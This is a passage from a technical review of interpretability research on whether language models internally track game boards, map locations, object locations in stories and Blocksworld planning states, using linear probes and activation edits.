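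Cao and colleagues tried to study the rules more directly. Their linear probes separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move that would have been legal for the other player. They then built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the layer-5 activation shifts from one move to the next and compares this distance with those in ordinary games. After an illegal move, the shifts tend to be shorter than usual. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector scores the illegal move higher about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The signal is weak, and they leave to later research whether it plays any part in the network's predictions.

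### Chess

Chess has six kinds of piece that move differently, so the state is richer. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested for it without a probe. Their notation writes a move as a starting square followed by an ending square, so "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. If the text stops after "f1", the network's next token shows which square it treats as a possible destination. A bishop on f1 cannot move to g1, so choosing g1 would suggest that the network has not registered the piece as a bishop. Merrill and colleagues proved that tracking the board from this notation is as hard as composing permutations of five objects.

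The test positions came after 51 to 100 moves, and their move sequences did not appear in the training data. A 12-layer transformer trained on 200,000 chess games chose a legal ending square 97.7% of the time, compared with 92.9% when trained on 50,000 games and 74.0% on 15,000. When the prompt named a piece that could legally move but was not the one the player moved, the best network's accuracy fell to 91.9%. To test only whether the model tracked where pieces were, the researchers trained another version in which a letter for the piece sometimes came before the move. Given "N" for knight, this version had to name a square with a knight that could move. After training on 200,000 games, it was right every time for the kind of piece that moved next and 99.6% of the time for other kinds.

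The researchers also trained networks whose attention could reach back only 50 tokens, or 25 moves. In chess, the current position contains nearly everything that matters for the next move, so a network that reliably passed a complete state forward shouldn't need older moves. Limiting attention lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points with 200,000 training games and by 6.9 with 50,000. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that carries all its information forward in a fixed-size state, reached 93.4% with the largest training set. The transformers therefore seem to get some of their accuracy by looking back at the original moves, although the best of them lost little when they could look back only 25 moves.

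Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two similar networks, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million chess games between human players, one character at a time. They made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games, each game differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the networks weren't replaying old ones. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states each square was in with 99.1% and 99.6% accuracy. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, mostly because so many squares are empty. For individual piece types, F1 scores were between 0.47 and 0.69 on untrained networks and at least 0.97 on trained ones.

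Probe accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. The larger network computed the board over twice as many layers, rather than as early as it could, and represented it slightly more accurately. Layers in networks of different sizes therefore can't be compared by counting from the bottom.

To test whether the networks use their representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Without the edit, only about 41% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, and most of the illegal moves used the missing piece. With the edit, 92% of its moves were legal. The edit also made other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. Editing a single layer of the smaller network worked best in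 the middle, with 85.5% success, compared with 7.7% at the first layer and 42.5% at the last.

The chess networks also show that a model can do worse in an unfamiliar position for reasons other than losing track of the board. Human games vary in quality, so a network has to estimate the players' skill to predict their moves well. Karvonen's probe distinguished low-rated from high-rated players with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. When he started games from positions reached by 20 random moves, the larger network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised the win rate to 43.2%. The skill probe classified nearly all of these games as played by weak players, so much of the drop probably came from imitating bad play.

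### Two routes to the same corner

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it tracks the state of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. Two very different boards can also allow the same moves for several hundred turns before some sequence is legal on only one of them.

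They therefore based their tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite automata, which implies that two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. On a regular street grid, "north, east" and "east, north" lead to the same corner, so any route that is possible after one is possible after the other. The compression test checks whether a model treats such pairs alike. It samples 30 complete continuations after the first history, and the model fails on that pair if it gives any turn in any of them a probability of 1% or less after the second history. The distinction test checks whether the model separates histories that lead to different states. Its recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the model treats as distinguishing, and its precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

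The main application used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest paths, one from shortest paths randomly disturbed to imitate traffic, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
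|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks predicted a legal turn nearly every time, and a linear probe could usually read the taxi's location. The first network found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. But the networks often produced different continuations for routes that ended in the same place. For the random-walk network, the compression score was perfect when the continuations were one turn long and 0.50 when they ran to the end of the trip, so a test of only the next turn would have missed the problem.

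Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that each network's routes implied. Their algorithm followed 6,400 generated routes along real streets and added a false street only when a route took a turn that didn't exist. The resulting maps had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether scattered mistakes could explain this, they corrupted correct routes at the random-walk network's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to Manhattan's real street map.

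The shortest-path network was also fragile. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. At 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network showed no loss at 10% and still completed 51% of its routes when 75% of turns were replaced.

On the same tests, the Othello network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression and kept producing legal games whatever moves the researchers forced on it. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, and with 10% of its moves replaced at random it completed only 5% of its games legally. Random games reach far more of the possible positions than expert games do, but the synthetic set was also more than a hundred times larger. Karvonen's results suggest that dataset size was a large part of the difficulty, because his probes and edits worked on a network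 trained on 16 million human games, but he did not run the compression test.

### What went wrong in Manhattan

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk network and reached a different conclusion about its map. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction per intersection. At layer 18 of 48, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network uses them, they chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's true location and added the direction for the other intersection. In 200 cases, the network then chose the right move for the new location 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the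 directions of random intersections.

The network also represents the streets. After the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the network a legal move, the intersection whose direction grew most was the correct next one for 76.6% of streets. A separate linear probe found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time when tested on intersections it had not trained on. These results go further than most of the game studies because they also concern how an action changes the state.

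The network also appears to update its position incrementally during a ride. Erasing the activations that carried its recent locations made the current location harder to read, while erasing the moves themselves did not. But the network can't be making one update per layer from the start of the ride, because rides last up to 99 moves and the location is readable at layer 18. It must sometimes combine several moves at once.

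Beckmann and colleagues trace the failures to superposition. The network packs 4,516 location directions mostly into 244 dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular. The angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48° on average. At that angle, a signal of strength 100 for the true intersection also registers as about 67 for the neighbour. The true intersection is still the most active when the signal is strong, but when the signal weakens and noise grows, a wrong one can overtake it. The network then favours turns that are legal at the wrong intersection.

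Many of these slips do no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions. If the network confuses two corners that both allow only north and south, its next turn is still legal, and the record of earlier locations can then correct the mistake. Slips do harm when the signal is even weaker or when several wrong intersections are active together. Removing the noise or strengthening the signal for the true location sharply reduced the probability of illegal turns, which is good causal evidence for this explanation.

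Vafa and colleagues' tests create these conditions. Training rides typically started 9 moves from their destination, while the trips used to reconstruct the map started a median of 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and still at least 20 from the goal made up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test distribution. In these states, the signal for the taxi's current location dropped abruptly. On rides like those in training, the signal had grown stronger as the taxi made more moves, although noise also increased. Much of the network's decline on long rides therefore comes from a combination that was rare in training, many moves already made with a destination still far away, and the number of moves alone can't explain it.

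Low compression scores are also ambiguous. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network internally represented the correct shared location after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the location at the end of the routes could still be read from the network in 99.8% of cases. The test therefore partly measures how well the network handles the long continuation, as well as whether it represents the two routes as equivalent.

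The repair was only partial. Constantly adding the correct location at layer 11 raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised compression only from 0.524 to 0.691. One fixed edit may be too crude, or something else may also be wrong. The defence also applies only to networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest paths, only 12.7% of intersections were readable with at least 90% accuracy, and in the noisy version 17.1%. Vafa and colleagues' probe had scored over 90% on both networks, but that score was an average over examples, which gives busy intersections more weight, and the two studies read the location in different ways. The original verdict of an incoherent map still looks right for these two networks.

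### From one board to ordinary text

The game and taxi studies show that learning to predict the next move can be enough for a network to represent a state that isn't in its input, and that the network then uses this representation. Good predictions don't guarantee this, however. The championship Othello network and the shortest-path taxi networks failed even though they had the same general design and training objective as the successful ones and their next moves were mostly or almost always legal.

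Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, makes the larger claim that language models trained only on text build world models in their activations, with Othello-GPT as the cleanest demonstration. Othello-GPT is not enough to support this claim, because it saw millions of games on one board, so training could give each square its own fixed directions in the model's activations. A story introduces new people, boxes and rooms, and a model has to form representations of them as it reads. Almost every token in an Othello game also depends on the state of the board, whereas much of ordinary text can be predicted without knowing where anything is. Dubois adds that Llama-2 encodes geography and calendar time, but those are mostly fixed facts that a model can store without updating anything.

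In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. But these models also learned from games on a single board, so their larger size does not by itself show that the finding extends to general-purpose models. Pretrained models fine-tuned to stack blocks, covered in a later section, are closer to general use.

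Vafa and colleagues did test general models directly, using puzzles about how three people are seated. The state in these puzzles is the set of seatings still possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one seating, but it scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. Given the Manhattan reanalysis, this low score doesn't show that GPT-4 had no record of the possible seatings. Settling that would require examining its activations, which OpenAI has not made available to outside researchers.

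## Pretrained models reading a text in which things change

Other pretrained models have openly available weights, so researchers can examine their activations. Since 2021, they have searched those activations for a representation of the situation a text describes. They first used probes to look for the whole state, and later traced how a model finds a single answer.

### From beakers to boxes

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) probed BART and T5 in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. In both models, an encoder reads the whole text in both directions before a decoder writes anything. The beaker stories that Andreas described came from Alchemy, one of the sets of texts used in the paper. On these stories, a linear probe got about 75% of the beakers right. On T5, it got all seven beakers right at once only 14.3% of the time, compared with 0% for assuming that nothing ever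 changes.

They also edited the encoder's output. Two texts began with the same beakers, but beaker 1 was then emptied in the first text and beaker 2 in the second. In the encoding of the first text, they replaced the description of beaker 2 with the version from the second text's encoding, then let the decoder continue. With the edited encoding, 75.4% of T5's next instructions could be carried out with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original encodings.

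Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy results and found that the contents of most beakers were easy to predict. In 62.7% of cases the beaker still had its starting contents. In another 24.9% it had become empty, which an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" reveals on its own. The probe was right on 86.8% of these cases and on 3.1% of the rest. The same objection applies to the editing experiment, because it used only emptied beakers.

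The boxes test was designed to close these loopholes. No operation empties a box outright, and the score depends on how many operations have affected the box in question. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. A GPT-3.5 model, which had trained on code as well as text, still gave the exact contents in more than a quarter of cases after seven operations on the box. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* later extended the comparison to open models and found that pretraining on code improved their entity tracking.

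In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) argue that the boxes format is closer to a programming puzzle than to reading. They wrote short, natural stories with one to four objects and asked where one object ended up. People picked the right place from a set of options 79.3% of the time. Pythia models reached human-level accuracy at 410 million parameters, and two models of about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. The comparison favours the models, because people had 40 seconds to read each story, while a transformer can attend to the text again when it answers. The scores also don't show whether a model kept a running record of the object's location or looked it up in the text when asked.

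### Tags that bind an object to its box

Even before anything moves, a model has to record which object goes with which box. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this with texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that LLaMA-30B marks the two members of each pair with a matching tag, which it adds to the ordinary representation of the word:

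activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. The researchers tested this by estimating the difference between the two country tags, averaged over many texts, and using it to swap the tags while leaving the countries in place. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, as expected if the model now matched Alice with Thailand. Swapping the name tags as well restored accuracy to at least 97%, and random vectors had almost no effect.

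*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traces the lookup through Llama-7B on box texts without operations. A set of 72 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, was enough to match the full model's accuracy of 66%. Suppose the text says that the apple is in Box F and ends with "Box F contains the". Some heads collect information at the first mention of Box F, and others carry it to the second mention and then to the last word. A final group uses it to attend to "apple" and copy the word. The earlier heads pass along the object's position in the text, so the object's identity stays at its original token until the last step.

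Additive tags work only if the model stores each object-tag pair at a separate token. If it added all the pairs into one vector, the sum of apple, key, tag 1 and tag 2 would be the same whichever object had which tag. That vector could show which objects the text mentions, but not where they are.

### Looking for the contents of every box

Tang and colleagues used texts with state changes. In one, the peach starts in Box 1, the apple in Box 0, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. The text then puts a watch into Box 1, removes the jar from Box 2, moves the apple to Box 1, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". They trained their global, local and mention probes at that last word, with one probe of each kind per layer for each of the 100 objects in the dataset.

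| Probes | What each predicts | Correct output for the clock | Correct output for the jar | Best score in CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | which box the object is in, if any | Box 2 | no box | below 0.3 |
| Local | whether it is in the queried box | no | no | nearly 0.9 |
| Mention | whether the text names it | yes | yes | high |

The scores cover only objects that the text mentions, because the others are easy to classify as absent. Chance is about 0.12 for the global probes and 0.5 for the local ones. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, which is evidence for on-demand retrieval.

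The local score is less impressive than it looks, because a probe that always output "no" would be right roughly 85% of the time. The objects are spread over seven boxes, so only about one in seven is in the queried box. An appendix gives more informative figures for the last layer, where the local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box and 57% of their positive outputs were correct. At the box number in the question, two words earlier, the figures were only 36% and 9%, so the model seems to gather the contents in the last few words.

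CodeLlama was also bad at the task. In the prompt format used for probing, it gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in at most 28.5% of cases for any number of operations. Llama-3.1-70B reached at most 56.3% in this format, but between 55% and 92% after seeing two worked examples. Tang and colleagues did not train global probes with the worked examples, where an accurate record would be more likely.

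In a second test, Tang and colleagues looked for incremental tracking across layers. In the example, Box 1 holds the peach, then the peach and the watch, and finally the peach, the watch and the apple. If the model applied the operations one after another at the last token, the earlier contents should be readable in lower layers than the final contents. The researchers trained probes for every earlier state and examined problems that the model had answered correctly. The earlier states were harder to read than the final one and were not consistently most readable in lower layers. This is evidence against a step-by-step update, but not against the pairwise method of the permutation-trained models, whose middle layers hold the effects of groups of operations rather than earlier states.

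### Adding an object and removing one

Tang and colleagues examined the operations separately to find out what the models do instead. For "put", they replaced the outputs of individual attention heads in CodeLlama with outputs from a text about other objects, to find the heads that mattered most to the answer. They found the same four stages that Prakash and colleagues had found for the opening description. The heads that read the "put" phrase were mostly different, but they passed on the object's position in the same activation directions. CodeLlama seems to treat a new object as one more entry in the list.

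The model's answers suggest that it doesn't combine the entries well. On texts with one "put" operation, the first object in its answer was correct 91% of the time, but the full list was correct about 19% of the time. Its answers usually included either the original objects or the added ones, rarely both.

"Remove" works differently, since the right answer must leave something out. Adding a "remove" phrase raised the model's scores for most objects in the text, but raised the removed object's score less, so it fell in the ranking. The object also fell when the phrase removed it from a box that the question didn't ask about. This suggested a tag that suppresses the object for every box.

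To locate the tag, the researchers trained probes to classify each object–box pair as never present, present or removed. The probes worked well around layers 5 to 10, both at the object's name and at the box number in the "remove" phrase. The researchers then erased from the activation everything the probe's weights respond to. Doing this at the object's name in an early layer often made the model include the removed object again, but doing it at the box number did not. The model therefore has information about which box the object left, but the tag it uses is tied only to the object.

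This works on the standard test because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 examples of each of three kinds of text where it should fail.

| Text | Correct answer | Model | Object wrongly left out | Failures repaired by erasing the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3; the text removes a hat from Box 0 | hat still in Box 3 | CodeLlama-13B | 84% | 66% |
| | | Llama-3.1-70B | 49% | 59% |
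| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill; the text removes the one in Box 0 | pill still in Box 3 | CodeLlama-13B | 56% | 73% |
| | | Llama-3.1-70B | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it into Box 0 | peach in Box 0 | CodeLlama-13B | 62% | 24% |
| | | Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 50% |

The pills example is the clearest case, because any reader would find an instruction to remove a hat that isn't there odd. Predicting new errors from a mechanism and then finding them is much stronger evidence than a probe score. The repair had only a weak effect when the peach was put back, probably because the model must also register that "put" came after "remove". The larger model almost never failed on that text, so it can't rely only on a permanent suppression tag.

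At the box number, the probes' accuracy on the current phrase's tags declined steadily as plan depth increased and more phrases came before it. These probes decode only what the current phrase does to one object and one box, so errors accumulating in a running state can't explain the decline.

### A decoder that does its own tracking

Liu's 98.1% for object locations seems to contradict all this. The score came from stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. The decoder first predicts where each person is and who holds each object, then applies a fixed rule:

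- If someone holds the object, its location is that person's location.
- If nobody holds it, its location is the same as after the previous sentence.

| Sentence | Mary | Holder of the football | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary goes to the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | unknown |
| Mary picks up the football. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| Mary goes to the garden. | garden | Mary | garden |
| Mary puts down the football. | garden | nobody | garden |
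| Mary goes to the office. | office | nobody | garden |

The third sentence doesn't mention the football, but the rule moves it with Mary. After the last sentence, the rule keeps the football in the garden by copying the previous row. The language model need not have stored that location, because the decoder stored it.

Liu compared several decoders on the same activations from Qwen2.5-7B, taken at the end of each sentence.

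| Decoder | Object locations right | Whole stories right |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for object locations | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| People and holders predicted separately for each sentence, then the rule | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| The same, with a fixed tendency for people and holders to stay as they were | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| The same, with changes that depend on the current sentence | 98.1% | 82.8% |

The rule alone adds little, since it can't correct wrong answers about people and holders. A fixed tendency to predict no change helps, but it is equally strong whether a sentence moves Mary or is about somebody else. The last decoder uses the current activation to score every possible change, such as Mary going from the kitchen to the garden. It can place Daniel after sentence 20 without finding his location in that sentence's activation, by detecting that the sentence doesn't move him and keeping its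 answer from sentence 19.

The decoder therefore gains almost 52 of the 98.1 percentage points only when it can carry information about people and holders from sentence to sentence. Not all of the remaining 46.2 points can be credited to Qwen either, because the same decoder did as well on raw word vectors. The score also hardly varied across five language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as one would expect if the decoder does the tracking. A version that used only the sentences so far still reached 97.3%, so looking ahead in the story explains little of the score.

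The predictions for single sentences are a better guide to what Qwen stores. Without links between sentences, the decoder got people's locations right 50.9% of the time. A probe would score about the same if it always located one of the four people correctly and guessed the other three with one-in-three accuracy. Liu gives no raw-word score for these simpler probes, so it isn't clear how much even their accuracy depends on information the model keeps from earlier sentences.

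The two studies largely agree if we set aside what Liu's decoder contributes. Neither found a complete state at a single token, although Liu probed before any question and Tang and colleagues after one. Both found that a sentence's activations show what that sentence changes. Tang and colleagues also tested whether these changes accumulate, by retraining their three-way probes to classify every object–box pair mentioned so far. Accuracy was close to the one third expected by chance. The activations seem to contain a list of separate changes, which Liu's decoder adds up sentence by sentence and CodeLlama combines when it reaches the question.

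### Why permutation models behave differently

The models fine-tuned on permutations did compute the current arrangement at every step. Tang and colleagues suspect that explicit names explain the difference. In the boxes test, a model can find the apple later by looking for the phrase that moved it. An instruction to swap the first and third places, however, names no object, and which objects it moves depends on everything before it.

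Kim and Schuster's harder texts fit this suggestion. One version includes operations such as moving "the contents" of one box to another, without saying what the contents are. The GPT-3.5 model's accuracy on these texts quickly approached that of a random baseline as the number of operations grew. A T5 model fine-tuned on such texts did much better, but nearly all its errors involved operations that depend on context.

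However, missing names are not enough to make a model update its whole state. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and an instruction then swaps the contents of the two boxes. A model could update both box-object pairs right after the swap, or it could leave them unchanged and, when asked about Box R, look up the object that started in Box S.

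The evidence favoured the second method. When the researchers transferred activations between texts in Gemma-2-9B, information about the answer came directly from the original mention of the sock, not through an updated record of Box R. Replacing the activation at the point of answering also had a stronger effect than replacing the one at the end of the swap sentence. In the same model, 38 of the 672 attention heads reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads. Transferring only the attention pattern of one group of these heads from a text that required the other object sharply raised the model's score for the rabbit, so this group evidently determines which part of the text the model takes the answer from.

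A single swap needs only one redirection, though, and a distractor swap adds none. A chain of overlapping swaps would require the model to compose the redirections, as in the permutation problem. Training also matters, because the permutation models had to output the arrangement after every operation, while ordinary pretraining rarely requires a model to give the contents of every box. No study here probed a pretrained model for the full state after many unnamed swaps. Doing so would help separate the effect of names from that of training.

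### What a failed global probe rules out

Tang and colleagues' probes could miss a global state if the model encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can't read, as happened when researchers labelled Othello discs black and white. If the model identifies boxes by their place in the list, the labels should still match, because the texts list the boxes in numerical order. Tang and colleagues did not try nonlinear global probes. A high score from one would have been ambiguous, since a flexible probe may do the tracking itself, but a low score would have strengthened their case.

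The global probes may have had too little training data. They learned from about 5,000 texts, which by a rough count gives only a few dozen true cases for each of the 700 object–box pairs. For the three-way probes, Tang and colleagues used the full training set to get more cases. The near-chance result for accumulated changes comes from that larger set, so it is better evidence against a running record than the global score is.

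The choice of token matters because a model may discard information about irrelevant boxes once it has read the question. Tang and colleagues also probed the full stop before the question and the other words of the question, and got their best results at the final word. So they probably didn't miss a complete, linearly readable state at the full stop, where a summary would be most natural.

Tang and colleagues have less evidence against a state spread over many tokens. A model could store each box's current contents at the latest mention of that box. They tested this by probing the box numbers in each operation. In CodeLlama, the probes found 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive outputs were correct. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. But Tang and colleagues probed only the last layer there, while the removal tags they found were clearest around layers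 5 to 10.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, report an intervention that suggests models store state across several tokens. They mainly studied counting identical items, in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. A linear probe could read the count at the final token, but changing that token's activation along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the activations of the last few items with those from another sequence carried over that sequence's count. The same kind of replacement in an object-tracking text carried over the other text's object locations. The activations over a short stretch of text must therefore have held information about earlier events, which wouldn't be necessary if the model only retrieved it from the original mentions. The result shows that a probe at one token can miss a record that the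 model keeps across several, but it doesn't overturn the account of CodeLlama, because the models were different and the object-tracking task involved swaps, which makes it closer to composing permutations than to the standard boxes test.

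## Probing the state at intermediate steps of a plan

Each action in a plan must be possible in the state that the earlier actions have produced. A model writing a plan is therefore less able to delay working out the current state than a model reading a story, which can often wait to locate an object until it is asked where the object is. Planning problems are also convenient for probing because their formal notation gives the exact state after every step.

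### Three blocks and six actions

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in stacks, and an arm moves them one at a time. The arm can lift a block only if no other block lies on it. Planning programs read such problems in a notation called PDDL. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes a version in which one file defines the predicates and actions, and another lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Four actions are enough for Blocksworld, and the table gives their preconditions and effects.

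| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x on table, x clear, arm empty | holding x | x on table, x clear, arm empty |
| put down x | holding x | x on table, x clear, arm empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty | holding x, y clear |
| unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, arm empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, arm empty |

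If a state is the set of predicates that are true, an action changes it as follows:

next state = (current state − predicates made false) ∪ predicates made true

Suppose block C starts on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a stack with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions. The last column counts how many of the 18 actions possible with three blocks are valid next.

| Step | Action | Stacks, bottom to top | Arm | Valid next actions |
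|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (initial state) | A–C, B | empty | 2 |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B | C | 3 |
| 2 | put down C | A, B, C | empty | 3 |
| 3 | pick up B | A, C | B | 3 |
| 4 | stack B on C | A, C–B | empty | 2 |
| 5 | pick up A | C–B | A | 2 |
| 6 | stack A on B | C–B–A | empty | 1 |

Describing three blocks takes 16 predicates: six for one block being on another, three each for a block being on the table, clear or held, and one for the arm being empty. The number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) counts 73 arrangements of four blocks.

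Some of these facts are much easier to get from the text than others. The name of the latest action always shows whether the arm is empty, since stacking and putting down empty it while the other two actions fill it. Whether B is on C after step 5 depends on step 4, and in a longer plan it could depend on a much earlier action or on the initial description. But every action names the blocks it affects, so the latest relevant action is always enough to determine this. Blocksworld therefore allows on-demand retrieval, as the boxes test does, and a correct plan doesn't prove that the model kept a running state.

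### Valid actions and readable facts

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on plans for three to five blocks and on a simplified delivery problem in which an airplane moves packages. Each training text gave the goal, the initial state and the actions, but not the states in between. The researchers compared three sources of training plans:

- Random walks take any valid action at each step, and the state where the walk ends becomes the goal.
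- Random walks without revisits exclude actions that lead back to a state the walk has already visited.
- Optimal plans come from Fast Downward, a program that searches for an efficient route to the goal.

Averaged over both problems, the models reached the goal in 99.2% of held-out cases. At least for the models trained on random walks, these cases mainly tested new pairings of starts and goals rather than unfamiliar arrangements. The full set of Blocksworld walks had 1,013 different goals, which is exactly the number of states that three, four or five blocks can form, including those with a block in the arm.

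The researchers had the model write a plan, cut the plan off at a random step and appended each possible next action in turn, valid or not. They averaged the activations over the appended action's tokens and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict whether the action was valid. F1 scores were close to 1.0 from the middle layers upwards, regardless of which plans the model had trained on. All the comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so they don't show how much of this information a probe could already read from Gemma before fine-tuning.

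A second set of probes predicted each predicate for the model trained on random walks. They predicted almost perfectly whether the arm was empty and did well on most other predicates, but did poorly on which block was on which. In the delivery problem, they did worst on the location of a package. Emami and colleagues note that predicates with more variable arguments scored lower, and suggest that uneven labels may be the reason, since the arm is empty about half the time but a given block is rarely on another given block. Another possible explanation is that a probe can tell that the arm is empty by detecting the word "stack" in the latest action, but can tell that B is on C only if the model has carried that fact forward from earlier in the text.

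The poor score for "on" is surprising given the validity result, because unstacking B from C is valid only if B is on C. A probe that classifies this action correctly must have access to that fact in some form. The most likely explanation is that the appended action names the two blocks. Once the model has processed "unstack B C", it can retrieve whether B is on C, and the probe can decode the result. The predicate probe has to decode the same fact after any action, including actions that involve neither block. Tang and colleagues found a similar split in CodeLlama, where probes could decode whether an object was in the queried box but not the location of every object. The Gemma results therefore fit on-demand retrieval at least as well as a stored state, although the study was not designed to distinguish them.

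The set of valid actions also doesn't fully specify the state. If four blocks form one stack, with A on B, B on C and C on D, the only valid action is to unstack A from B. Swapping C and D changes the state but not the set of valid actions, so a probe that predicts validity perfectly could still fail to distinguish the two states.

### Legal moves that the model considers unlikely

Emami and colleagues also ranked every possible next action by the average log-probability that the models assigned to its tokens. They counted a plan as a success only if every valid action ranked above every invalid one.

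| Training plans | Blocksworld | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without revisits | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

The validity probes were nearly perfect on all these models, so the researchers conclude that the activations can separate valid from invalid actions even when the output probabilities do not. That is correct, but the models may still use what they represent. A model trained on optimal plans learns to predict the next step of an efficient plan. Most valid actions are detours, so a good predictor should give them almost no probability, just as it should for invalid actions. Ranking valid detours above invalid actions would therefore do little to improve its predictions.

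The training data also explains much of the middle row. In Blocksworld, the next action can always undo the last one, for instance by putting a block back down. Walks without revisits never do this, so after the first action there is always at least one valid action that the model has never seen in that position. The whole plan fails the ranking test if the model ranks this action below even one invalid action.

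In another condition, the training texts also included the full state after every action, so the model could read the current state instead of computing it. This made no significant difference to the validity probes and changed the rankings in no consistent direction. Planning got worse in several cases. For example, the model trained on random walks with written states reached the goal in 75% of Blocksworld problems and only 5% of delivery problems. These failures seem to reflect too little training rather than a flaw in writing the state down, because the texts were much longer and training on additional plans raised the average success rate for models with written states to 97%.

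### Six to ten blocks

The researchers then tested the Blocksworld models without written states on 261 problems with six to ten blocks. The table shows the percentage of plans that reached the goal, followed by the percentage that contained only valid actions.

| Training plans | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 0 / 72 | 0 / 60 | 0 / 55 | 0 / 51 | 0 / 58 |
| Random walks without revisits | 53 / 53 | 28 / 30 | 6 / 14 | 2 / 16 | 0 / 4 |
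| Optimal plans | 59 / 64 | 31 / 40 | 14 / 23 | 6 / 16 | 6 / 10 |

The validity probes still scored well on these problems, even for the model that never reached a goal. More than half of that model's plans consisted entirely of legal moves, so it could evidently tell which moves were legal, a separate ability from choosing moves that lead to the goal.

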